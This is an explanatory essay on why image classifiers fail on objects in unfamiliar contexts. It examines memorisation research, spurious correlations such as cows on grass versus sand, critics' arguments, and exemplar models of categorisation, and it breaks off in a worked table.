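# Why image classifiers that memorise cases fail on objects in unfamiliar contexts

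## The argument and the terms it uses

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cow", "camel" or "car". A training procedure, rather than a programmer, builds the rule that connects pictures with labels, usually from thousands or millions of pictures that people have already labelled. Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of simple arithmetic. They do very well on pictures that resemble their training data, but often much worse when a familiar object appears in an unusual setting.

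Critics of machine vision argue that classifiers fail on objects in unfamiliar contexts because they remember particular training pictures and never learn what the objects in them are. The critics conclude that the training data has to show every object in every kind of setting, and that nobody can foresee what a classifier will do with an object that was missing from its training data. The words "memorise", "context" and "unseen" each have more than one meaning in this argument, so they need careful definitions.

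### Training and testing a classifier

In their review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe training a network on a large collection of pictures, each labelled with its category. The network takes in a picture as an array of pixel values and outputs a score for each category. Before training, the right category seldom gets the highest score. A formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the right answer. For each of the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, the training algorithm calculates whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight in the direction that lowers it. The algorithm repeats this on small batches of pictures until the average loss stops falling.

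The usual loss for classifiers takes two steps to compute. First, a function called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results for all categories. In *Softmax Regression Implementation*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, scores of 1.0 for "cat", 2.2 for "chicken" and 0.3 for "dog" become 21%, 69% and 10%. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's share, so it is 2.30 if that share is 10%, 0.69 if it is 50% and zero if it is 100%.

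The formula does not include which part of the picture produced the score. A network that gives 99% to "cow" because of the animal has the same loss as one that gives 99% to "cow" because of the grass. The percentages also always add up to 100 over the labels on the list, so a classifier with only the labels "cow" and "camel" divides the full 100% between them even when the picture shows a bicycle.

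After training, developers measure accuracy on a test set of pictures kept out of training. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that developers commonly split the available pictures at random, so the training and test sets come from the same sources in the same proportions. In the textbook chapter's example, a very small classifier with 7,850 weights trains on 60,000 pictures of clothing, then labels about 84% of them correctly and about 83% of the 10,000 held-out ones. The gap between its accuracy on the two sets is tiny because 7,850 weights cannot store 60,000 images. Deep networks have far more room to store images. LeCun and colleagues put a typical system of 2015 at up to hundreds of millions of weights.

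### Features, contexts and distributions

A feature is a measurable property of an image that a model computes and uses to choose a label. In a deep network, training selects the features. According to LeCun and colleagues, the first layer typically responds to edges at particular places and angles, the next to small arrangements of edges, and later layers to combinations that match parts of familiar objects. The network's representation of an image is the list of numbers these layers produce just before the network chooses a label. A good representation should depend little on an object's pose or surroundings. LeCun and colleagues point out that two Samoyeds (a breed of white, wolf-like dog) in different poses and places may share almost nothing pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on the same background may look nearly identical.

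The representation should ignore the context, which is everything in the picture except the object's identity, including the background, lighting, viewpoint, pose and neighbouring objects. It should keep the core features, which belong to the object itself and predict its label in every context. For example, the shape of a cow's head is a core feature, and the pasture behind the cow is part of the context.

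Whether a test can detect the difference depends on where its pictures come from. Statisticians treat a set of pictures as a sample from a probability distribution P(X, Y), where X is the image and Y is its label. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines test data as in-distribution when P(X, Y) is the same in testing as in training, so that both sets have the same mix of pictures and labels. Otherwise, the test data is out-of-distribution. With enough training pictures, a classifier that has a low average error on them should also have a low average error on new pictures from the same distribution, but this reasoning doesn't extend to pictures from a different distribution.

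### Cows on grass and camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Suppose developers train a network to tell cows from camels, and most of their cow pictures show green pastures while most of their camel pictures show deserts. The network learns the training set well but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it lowered its loss with a simple rule that classifies green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

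Arjovsky and colleagues offered this story as a thought experiment, though writers sometimes retell it as a finding. It builds on a more modest observation in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which shows three photographs of cows with the labels that Clarifai, a commercial tagging service, gave them. Clarifai labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For a cow in another uncommon setting, it gave the label "mammal" but not "cow".

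*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) puts the example in numerical form. Let *s* be the share of cows among the pictures and *p* the chance that an animal stands on its usual ground. Then cows on grass make up *ps* of the data, cows on sand (1 − *p*)*s*, camels on sand *p*(1 − *s*) and camels on grass (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*). With as many cows as camels and a 90% chance of the usual ground, those shares are 45%, 5%, 45% and 5%. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is right on 90% of the training pictures and about 90% of a random test set, since the random split gives both sets the same mix, but it is wrong on every cow on sand. A rule based on the animal's shape that was also right on 90% of the pictures would get the same test score, so the two rules can't be distinguished by the score alone. In the synthetic data, the numbers that represent the background are a hundred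 times larger than those that represent the animal, which makes the background the more conspicuous cue.

The link between cows and grass is a spurious correlation, meaning a link between label and context that holds in the training data but not where people use the model. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) defines the term using a mask that marks each pixel 1 if it belongs to the object and 0 if it does not. The pixels marked 1 (the foreground) determine the label, and the pixels marked 0 (the background) determine another attribute, here grass or sand. A spurious correlation exists when that attribute is correlated with the label in the training data although the background does not cause the label. This definition is precise but narrow, because lighting, viewpoint and pose are also part of the context and they change the object's pixels.

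Bell and Wang (2026) explain in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, for instance because a third factor produces both sides of it. Very few of the 65 machine-learning papers they sampled relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead asked more practical questions, such as whether the correlation is relevant to the task or holds on new data. The argument about memorising classifiers depends on whether the correlation holds on new data. Cows do usually stand on grass, and a classifier that will only ever see pastures loses nothing by relying on that correlation. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly call a correlation spurious if one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past.

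### Three meanings of "unseen"

An "unseen object" may be any of three things, and for a classifier they pose quite different problems.

- **A new individual of a known class in a familiar setting.** This is a cow that appears in no training picture, standing on a pasture much like the pastures in the training data. Every ordinary test set consists of such cases, and they are in-distribution.
- **A known class in an unfamiliar context.** This is a cow on a beach, where the training data rarely or never showed a cow on sand. Tamang and colleagues use a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is on the list, and the classifier ought to find it.
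- **An unknown class.** This is a kind of object that no training label covers, such as the fox that Tamang and colleagues imagine in front of a classifier for cats and dogs. No label on the list is correct. The best that a system could do is to decline to answer, and the plain classifier described above has no way of declining.

The technical vocabulary makes it easy to confuse the last two. Tamang and colleagues count both the dog in the raincoat and the fox as out-of-distribution, but researchers who build detectors for out-of-distribution pictures often don't count both. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents one such detector, counts only new classes as out-of-distribution. It treats a known class with a changed appearance as in-distribution, because the classifier should be able to label it. A cow on a beach is therefore out-of-distribution by Tamang and colleagues' definition and in-distribution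 by *COOkeD*'s. An argument about contexts needs the wider definition, which includes any change in the mix of pictures.

Beery and colleagues deliberately limited their tests to recognition of the same animal species against new camera backgrounds in the same region, and left never-before-seen species to later work.

### What the critics said

The most quoted version of the argument is *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* (Marcus, 2016), an interview that the online magazine Edge published on 4 May 2016. Gary Marcus was then a professor of psychology at New York University and head of the start-up Geometric Intelligence. He said that driverless cars are terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but struggle with snow, rain or anything new to them. People can use common sense to work out what a strange thing on the road might be, he said, "but the systems are just memorizing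 things". His example from vision was a Google program that captioned photographs. It could plausibly caption a dog catching a Frisbee, but it described a street sign with stickers on it as a refrigerator with food in it.

Marcus also gave the general reason that machine learning relies on the test set being similar to the training set. He said that developers who find that a system works have no formal proof that it will keep working. For example, if a company trains cars on the safe streets of Palo Alto and then takes them to Iraq, he said, "who knows what happens".

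Beery and colleagues, three computer-vision researchers at Caltech, had a similar suspicion. They observed that learning algorithms need far more data than people do, that it is hard to transfer what a network has learned to a new task, and that, anecdotally, vision algorithms do badly on datasets other than their own. They took this to suggest that current algorithms "rely mostly on rote pattern-matching" instead of abstracting visual concepts that would carry over to new situations. In their introduction, they gave this as a motive for their study, which measured how much accuracy classifiers lose when wildlife cameras are in new places.

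*Deep Nets* (2018), by Yuille and Liu, attributes networks' oversensitivity to context to the limited size of datasets. A dataset contains only some of the contexts in which an object can occur, and the network becomes biased towards those. In early captioning data, for example, giraffes appeared only with trees, so the generated captions left out giraffes wherever there were no trees. Yuille and Liu did not think that collecting more pictures would solve this, because the number of possible scenes grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary in them. Marcus took the same view of self-driving cars. His 2023 article *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* reprints long passages of the Edge interview and adds that, however much data the cars train on, "there's always something new".

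Marcus returned to the subject on 1 August 2024 in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, where he wrote that current machine learning is "lousy at outliers", meaning unusual cases far from the training examples. He quoted Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who had commented in a Wall Street Journal video on a driver-assistance system that failed to recognise an overturned double trailer. Koopman said the system had not trained on pictures of one and "just didn't know what it was". Anyone would have seen that something big lay in the road, but a system without a bunch of examples "may have no idea what's going on". Marcus attributed the problem to neural networks' lack of a good way to acquire sufficiently general abstractions, such as a rule against running into big things.

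Koopman's overturned trailer shows how the critics conflate different meanings of "unseen" in their examples. The trailer is a known class in an unfamiliar pose if the system had a label for trailers, and an unknown class if it didn't.

### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument step by step. Put in order, their claims amount to this:

1. Classifiers fit many of their training pictures by remembering them.
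2. What they remember takes the place of core features.
3. So they miss objects in unfamiliar contexts.
4. So the training data must cover the contexts.
5. So behaviour towards unseen objects cannot be foreseen.

Premise 1 is Marcus's "just memorizing". It concerns what happens during training, and as it stands it is silent about cows on beaches.

Premise 2 links two faults that Geirhos and colleagues keep separate. They call it overfitting when a rule works on the training pictures but fails on held-out pictures from the same distribution, as one would expect from a network that had merely stored the fact that one particular photograph shows a cow. They call a rule a shortcut when it works on both sets and fails only when the mix of pictures changes, as "grass means cow" does. Remembering individual pictures looks like overfitting, while the failure on the beach comes from a shortcut, so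 anyone who blames that failure on memorising has to explain how the one leads to the other.

Premise 3 is a claim about accuracy, which experiments can check. Premise 4 turns this claim into a requirement on data, and its strictness depends on what "cover" means. The word might mean that the data must contain every pairing of object and context, which Yuille and Liu consider impossible, or only enough variety for a classifier to stop relying on the background.

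Premise 5 is Marcus's remark about Iraq. The preceding steps concern known classes in unfamiliar contexts, but "unseen objects" also includes unknown classes, for which the classifier has no correct label. "Behaviour" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the label the classifier outputs or what a car does in response to that label.

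## What it means to memorise a training image, and why it can help

Premise 1 is that classifiers fit many of their training images by memorising them. Testing it requires finding out whether networks can memorise that many images, whether they do so with ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, and how this affects their accuracy on new images.

### Fitting labels that no rule could predict

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether a network has room to memorise its training images. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as ships, frogs and cats, and replaced every training label with one drawn at random. One ship might be labelled "frog" and the next "cat". Because the images gave no clue to these labels, a network could only get them right by tying each label to its own picture.

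A network called Inception, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training pictures, using the same settings as for the true labels. Zhang and colleagues had expected training to stall or slow down substantially. The network got 9.78% of the test pictures right, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. When trained on the true labels, it also reached 100% on the training pictures, but it got 85.75% of the test pictures right. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger version of Inception learned 95.20% of the random labels, and about 90% with the usual safeguards against overfitting switched on. Networks could also learn labels for images of random noise.

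The researchers also randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted every such training set perfectly, and their test error climbed steadily with the share of random labels until it reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At intermediate shares, a single network learned the general pattern in the correct labels and memorised the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labelling of *n* pictures made of *d* numbers each. For 50,000 pictures of 3,072 numbers, that is 103,072 weights, and Inception has sixteen times as many.

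The experiment shows only what networks are capable of. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, the older theory tied good test results to simple models, which have too little capacity to fit arbitrary labels. Deep networks have that capacity and still do well on new natural pictures, so a training accuracy of 100% doesn't show whether a network memorised its pictures or learned what they have in common.

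Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on the same randomly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, changing only the random starting weights. All 20 ended up agreeing on the training pictures. On test pictures, each network grew more confident during training while the networks disagreed more and more, and a given test picture was equally likely to get any of the ten labels. In contrast, 20 networks trained with true labels agreed closely on both training and test pictures. This counts against the strong version of the critics' claim, that ordinary classifiers only memorise. If they did, their answers on new pictures would depend on the starting weights in the same way as those of the networks trained on random labels.

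Even with random labels, the networks did not store each picture separately. Attri and Guth counted how many times a network had to see each picture before it got 95% of the training set right. If it stored each picture separately, that number should not depend on the size of the training set. Instead, it followed a curve *a* + *b*/*n*, where *n* is the number of training pictures. For random labels, the curve gives nearly 60 showings per picture with 3,125 pictures and about 36 with 50,000. Adding unrelated pictures with meaningless labels made each one quicker to learn, and Attri and Guth don't yet know why. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) also found an effect beyond storage. Networks first trained on random labels sometimes learned new pictures better afterwards, though in other conditions this first training hurt because the later layers had become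 too specialised.

### The memorisation score

To find out what happens with true labels, researchers needed a measure for single pictures. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, supplied it. Let *S* be the training set, *A* the training procedure and *h* the classifier that the procedure produces. Picture number *i* is *x*ᵢ, with the label *y*ᵢ. Its memorisation score is

mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) = Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ, training on *S*] − Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ, training on *S* without picture *i*]

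The formula uses probabilities because training involves chance. Training starts from random weights and goes through the pictures in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different classifiers.

Suppose that a training set contains a picture of a cow on a beach, and that 95% of models trained with this picture label it "cow", compared with 20% of models trained without it. The score is the difference, 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, so the models label the picture correctly mostly because they were trained on it. For a cow on a pasture, the figures might be 99% and 97%, a score of 0.02, because models can learn the same thing from thousands of other pictures. A cow mislabelled "camel" would score close to 1, since no model would call it a camel without having been trained on that label. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score passes a fixed value such as 0.5.

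This definition of memorisation is narrower than several others. A network fits a picture when it predicts the picture's training label. It fits both the beach cow and the pasture cow, but memorises only the beach cow. Training accuracy reflects only the first term of the formula.

Overfitting describes a whole model, while memorisation is scored for each image. Feldman shows that the average memorisation score, taken over possible training sets, equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. A classifier with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.24. But you can't tell from the gap which pictures are responsible for it, or whether remembering them did any harm, since a model may memorise more and also do better on the test. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) review the many definitions of memorisation in *SoK* and conclude that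 memorising and overfitting are distinct, noting that memorising usually begins earlier in training.

The score also depends only on whether the network predicts the right label, not on whether it stores the pixels. A picture can score 1 even if nobody could reconstruct it from the network's weights.

*What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) lists six definitions of memorisation in use, one of which counts any prediction based on a spurious correlation. Adopting that one makes premise 2 true by definition. Under Feldman's definition, the cows that the rule "grass means cow" gets right have very low memorisation scores, because a network would learn the rule just as well without any one of them. A classifier could therefore depend on the background for most of its answers while having memorised very few pictures.

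### Estimating the score with thousands of models

Nobody can compute the score directly for a large dataset. For a reasonably precise estimate, one would have to leave out each picture in turn and retrain about a hundred times, which means millions of training runs for 50,000 pictures. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way round this. (Chiyuan Zhang had also led the random-label study.) The method works as follows:

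1. Draw a random 70% of the training pictures and train a network on them from scratch.
2. Repeat with a fresh random 70% each time, 2,000 times for ImageNet and 4,000 times for CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes.
3. For any one picture, sort the finished networks into those that trained on it and those that did not. With 2,000 networks, the groups number about 1,400 and 600.
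4. Subtract the share of the second group that labels the picture correctly from the share of the first.

Every network contributes to the estimate for every picture, which saves computation. By the researchers' error formula, the typical error with 2,000 networks is at most about 0.05. The estimates are for training on 70% of the data. Scores for the full set would probably be somewhat lower, because a picture has more similar pictures in a larger training set.

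About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures scored 0.3 or more. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training pictures scored above 0.25. Scores were much lower on MNIST, a large set of handwritten digits with little variety. Feldman and Zhang found that pictures with scores near 0 were typical members of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Premise 1 is therefore right that classifiers remember many of their pictures, if "many" means about a third. For the other two-thirds of ImageNet, leaving a picture out of training made little or moderate difference to how the classifier labelled it, so "just memorizing" doesn't describe how the classifier handles those pictures.

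Feldman and Zhang then removed the 32% and trained new networks on the rest. Accuracy on the test set fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when they removed the same number of pictures at random. The difference is small, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if memorised pictures were useless, especially since the removed set included the mislabelled ones.

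### Why it can pay to remember rare pictures

Feldman had predicted a result of this kind with what is now called the long-tail theory. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, show many species, some close up, some in foliage and some against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but together the rare ones make up a large share of the data. Subpopulations depend on the features that the learning procedure uses and don't have to match categories a person would name, so cows on sand could be one subpopulation or several.

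A training set of *n* pictures will contain only one picture from some subpopulations. If the network can't work out that picture's label from the rest of the data, whether it should memorise the label depends on how common the subpopulation is. If one new picture in *n* belongs to the subpopulation, memorising the label improves accuracy by about 1/*n*. If the subpopulation is so rare that it never appears again, memorising the label gains nothing. One example isn't enough to tell which case applies.

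One of Feldman's examples illustrates this with a training set of *n* = 1,000 pictures. Half of all pictures come from 500 subpopulations, each with a frequency of one in a thousand, and the other half come from 500,000 subpopulations, each with a frequency of one in a million. The training set will then contain about 684 pictures that are the only ones from their subpopulation, about 184 from the more frequent subpopulations and about 500 from the very rare ones. The training procedure can't distinguish the two kinds. If it had the frequencies, it could ignore the 500 and lose about 0.05% in accuracy. If it ignores all 684, it has to guess on an additional 18% of new pictures. It is therefore better to memorise all of them, including the 500 that are almost useless.

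Feldman turned this into a theorem. In its simplest form, the expected error of any learning procedure is at least

(lowest achievable error) + τ₁ × (expected number of single pictures that the procedure mislabels)

where τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹], and α is the frequency of a subpopulation picked at random. The fraction gives the average frequency of a subpopulation that has turned up exactly once in *n* pictures. In the example with 1,000 pictures, τ₁ comes to about 0.27/*n*.

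For a more realistic case, Feldman used a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the most common one, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training pictures, τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*, and about 17% of the training pictures are the only ones from their subpopulation. Mislabelling all of them would add 0.17 × 0.47, or roughly 8 percentage points, to the error. With ten classes, a guess is right one time in ten, so guessing their labels would add only about 7 points. The best possible procedure has an error of about 15% here, so one that doesn't memorise has an error of about 22%.

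The theory also covers wrong labels. If a picture is unlike any other in the training set and its label is more likely to be right than any other label, the model should memorise it, even though some of these labels will be wrong. If a mislabelled picture resembles many others in the training set, the model can learn the correct label from them, and memorising the wrong one may do harm.

Not memorising noticeably raises a classifier's error only under two conditions. First, the data must contain enough subpopulations with frequencies near 1/*n*. If every subpopulation is either much more common or much rarer than that, Feldman proves that ignoring pictures that are the only ones from their subpopulation adds almost no error, however many there are. Second, the network must apply what it learns from one picture to others in the same subpopulation, which Feldman calls coupling. He shows that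 this holds for some simpler methods and argues, without proof, that it probably holds for deep networks too.

Differential privacy provides indirect evidence that memorising helps. It strictly limits how far any single training example can change the model, which prevents the model from memorising individual labels. In results that Feldman cites, privately trained models got 98% on handwritten digits, against 99.2% for the same models trained normally, and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, against 92.8%. The extra mistakes are mostly on atypical pictures, as the theory predicts. This isn't a clean test, though, because private training adds noise that can also interfere with learning from common pictures.

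### How far a memorised picture reaches

The theory makes a prediction that is easier to check, which is that many memorised training pictures should each improve accuracy on a few particular test pictures. Feldman and Zhang measured this with a second score, the influence of a training picture on a test picture. It uses the same subtraction as the memorisation score, but with the networks' accuracy on the test picture instead of the training picture. They could calculate it from the thousands of networks they had already trained.

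They then looked for pairs of training and test pictures from the same class in which the training picture had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of classifying the test picture correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test pictures in those pairs | Share of the test set | Test pictures that depend on a single training picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
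| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

To measure how much these training pictures helped, the researchers retrained on CIFAR-100 without them. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test pictures it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. As in the theory, each memorised picture helped with a handful of new pictures and had hardly any effect on the rest.

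In most of the pairs Feldman and Zhang examined, the two images were visibly similar. This limits how much memorising can help a network recognise a cow in an unfamiliar context. If the training set contains one cow on a beach, a network that remembers it may recognise another cow on a similar beach, but these results provide no evidence that it would recognise a cow in a car park. The test pictures also came from the same sources as the training pictures, so the measured benefits are all in-distribution.

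Some of the benefit comes from how people collected the data. When a training image's influence on a test image was above 0.4, the two were nearly always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. CIFAR-100 has many such pairs, and remembering the training image is then almost the same as having seen the test image in advance. But more than 80% of the influences that Feldman and Zhang found were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same set of photographs, so near-duplicates explain only part of the effect.

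As a shortcut, they also trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its representation and retrained only the last layer, 4,000 times, on random 70% subsets. Only 38 pictures had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen representation already placed the memorised pictures close to others of their class, so the last layer had little left to memorise. Memorising therefore happens in the same layers that compute general features, not in a separate list of exceptions in the last layer.

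### Combining features that appeared once

Later work found a case in which memorised pictures help with test examples that don't resemble them. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), Zhou, Ma and Ge start with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Each training example contains a few features, some common and many rare. The researchers prove that a model which fits its training data as closely as possible, using the smallest weights that do so, can learn the right weight for most of the rare features it saw only once. It can then give accurate answers for examples that combine several rare features, even if no training example combined them.

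The proof depends on most training examples having at most one rare feature. The model learns the common features from the many examples that contain only common features. In an example with one rare feature, it can subtract the common part, and whatever remains must be due to the rare feature. If two rare features had always appeared together, the model could not separate their contributions to the remainder.

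To see whether neural networks can do the same, Zhou and colleagues gave them three pictures of symbols at a time and asked for the sum of the symbols' values. Most of the symbols were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. Each of these characters had a value from 0 to 9 and appeared exactly once in the training data. Each test example contained two of them, a combination that never occurred in training.

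A network that processed each picture separately and then added the three results had a test loss of 0.18. When the researchers trained it with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that made it fit the training data less exactly, the test loss rose to 2.87, although the training loss barely changed. Memorising the rare characters let this network handle new combinations. But a network that mixed the three pictures from its first layer had a test loss of about 23 whether it memorised or not.

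That dependence on design matters for photographs. A cow on a beach is also a new combination of things that a network may have seen separately. Zhou and colleagues show that a network that memorises can handle new combinations, which the critics deny. But their successful networks received the parts as separate pictures. A photograph mixes the animal and the beach in one grid of pixels, which is closer to the design that failed. Their theorem also covers only linear models, and their experiments used small networks. They warn that memorising can hurt when a rare feature is mislabelled or spuriously correlated with something else, and later parts of the argument depend on this danger.

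### Newer measurements and the doubts about necessity

Larger networks have more room to memorise, but they do not always memorise more. Lukasik and colleagues estimated scores for networks of different sizes, training 400 models for each setting. On CIFAR-100, the average score rose as networks grew from 8 to 20 layers, then fell slightly up to 110 layers. By 20 layers the networks already got nearly every training picture right, so the first term of the score could hardly rise further. Deeper networks kept getting better at pictures they had not trained on, which lowers the score. On ImageNet, where the networks did not reach 100% training accuracy, the average was still rising with size. The scores also moved towards the extremes, so that most were close to either 0 or 1. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) also reports that scores on CIFAR-100 were lower for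 deeper networks, though two of the deeper ones overfitted, and that scores soon levelled off as networks got wider.

The pictures that larger networks memorised more were often ambiguous or mislabelled, which raises doubts about the theory. Lukasik and colleagues also studied distillation, in which a small network learns from the outputs of a large one instead of directly from the labels. Distillation reduced memorising, mainly of these pictures, and improved accuracy. So at least some of what a network ordinarily memorises makes it less accurate.

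A similar result comes from CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. *Captured by Captions* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) adapted the memorisation score by comparing how well a picture and its caption match in a model trained on the pair and in one trained without it. Pairs with wrong or imprecise captions scored highest, followed by atypical pairs. Removing such pairs from the training data improved the model's performance, the opposite of what Feldman and Zhang found for ImageNet. However, *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) supports Feldman. It found that networks trained on images without labels also memorised atypical pictures, and that this helped them with later tasks. The two results are compatible because the theory makes memorising worthwhile when a rare example's label is probably right, and captions collected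 from the web are often wrong.

An older objection comes from Devansh Arpit and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that some safeguards against overfitting make networks worse at learning random labels without making them much worse on real ones. They concluded that networks don't need to memorise. Feldman replied that nearly all of these networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly but scored at most 78% on the test set, so they must have memorised a good deal. The two safeguards that did reduce the fit, to around 97%, were the ones where networks that memorised less also did worse on the test set.

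The most direct recent test is by Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network on the true ImageNet labels and added a second output layer to predict a random label, one of 100,000, that they had assigned to each picture. Only the extra layer learned from the random labels, so it could succeed only if the network's ordinary representation already distinguished individual pictures. By the end of training, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. The researchers then added a penalty that pushed the rest of the network towards representations from which the extra layer could not predict the random labels.

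The penalty raised test accuracy on the full ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. It brought no gain on smaller portions of ImageNet, and even at low strength it lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has far fewer pictures per class. On a version of ImageNet in which many classes have only a few pictures, the network could no longer recognise the rare classes. Becker and colleagues suggest that when examples are plentiful, a network without access to individual details has to find what a class really has in common, but that when examples are few, what they share may be a coincidence of sampling, and the network does better to remember each one.

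Their 1.5-point gain is weaker evidence against memorising than it looks. When they checked the other layers, the random labels had become easier to read from layers 2 to 6, so the memorising had moved to earlier layers. When they applied the penalty to all twelve layers, memorising fell throughout the network, but test accuracy no longer improved. By contrast, *ResMem* (2023) describes a method that adds an explicit memory of training pictures to an ordinary network. The method raised a small network's test accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 56.46% to 59.66%, closing part of the gap to the next larger model.

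Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that the theory treats rare classes, unusual but correctly labelled pictures of common classes, and plain errors as one long tail, although a developer would want a network to remember the first two and forget the errors. Feldman's answer is that the training procedure often can't tell them apart from the data alone. Li and colleagues don't dispute that current methods fail at this, and they point out that, as a result, a method that stops a network from remembering errors will also stop it from remembering unusual but valid pictures, such as the only cow on a beach.

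## Whether storing examples rules out learning general features

Premise 2 is that what a classifier remembers takes the place of core features. It assumes that the more examples a classifier stores, the less it learns about what they have in common. Some systems only store examples and compare new cases with them, so their behaviour is a good test of this assumption.

### Classifying by comparison

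Nearest-neighbour classification is the simplest method that stores examples. The program keeps every training picture with its label. To label a new picture, it finds the *k* closest stored pictures and gives the most common label among them. With *k* = 1, it labels every training picture correctly, because the closest stored picture is the picture itself. Although it has memorised the training set, it can still do well on new pictures. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, given enough examples, the *k* = 1 rule makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible classifier on cases from the same distribution.

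How well a classifier that stores examples works in practice depends on how it measures the distance between images. Comparing pixels would put a Samoyed next to the white wolf from the earlier example, while comparing good representations would put it next to other Samoyeds.

Psychologists have two main accounts of how people learn categories. On the prototype account, people form a summary of each category, such as the average of its members, and compare new things with that. On the exemplar account, they remember individual members and compare new things with those. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed an influential exemplar model in 1978, which Robert Nosofsky extended in the 1980s as the generalized context model. *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory* gives the formulas for both accounts. For a new item *i* and a stored example *j*, the exemplar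 model has three steps:

1. **Distance:** *d*ᵢⱼ = Σ *w*ₘ |*x*ᵢₘ − *x*ⱼₘ|. The model takes the difference between the two items on each feature *m*, multiplies it by that feature's attention weight *w*ₘ and adds up the results. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1.
2. **Similarity:** *s*ᵢⱼ = e^(−*c* × *d*ᵢⱼ). Similarity is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 with distance. The sensitivity *c* sets how fast it falls.
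3. **Choice:** P(A | *i*) = (summed similarity to the examples of A) / (summed similarity to the examples of A and B).

The prototype model uses the same weights and sensitivity as the exemplar model, but it measures the distance to each category's prototype instead of to every example. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* explains that the closest examples count for much more than the others in the exemplar model because similarity falls exponentially with distance.

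The exemplar model often describes people well. In *An Eye-Tracking Study of Multiple Feature Value Category Structure Learning*, it fitted the answers of 27 of 42 learners better than the prototype model did, and the prototype model fitted better for almost none. *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events* reports that people trained to remember particular cases could still generalise to new ones. These experiments use small artificial categories, so they don't show how people recognise cows, but they do show that people can remember individual cases and still sort new ones correctly.

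### The same memory with different weights

Suppose the memory contains one cow on grass and one camel on sand, and the test picture is a cow on sand. Each picture has two features, background and body shape, and a mismatch on either counts as a difference of 1. The test picture differs from the stored cow only in background and from the stored camel only in shape. With a sensitivity of 3, the model gives these results:

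| Weight on background | Weight on shape | Similarity to the cow on grass | Similarity to the camel on sand | Chance of answering "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | e^(−2.7) = 0.067 | e^(−0.3) = 0.741 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | e^(−0.3) = 0.741 | e^(−2.7) = 0.067 | 0.92 |

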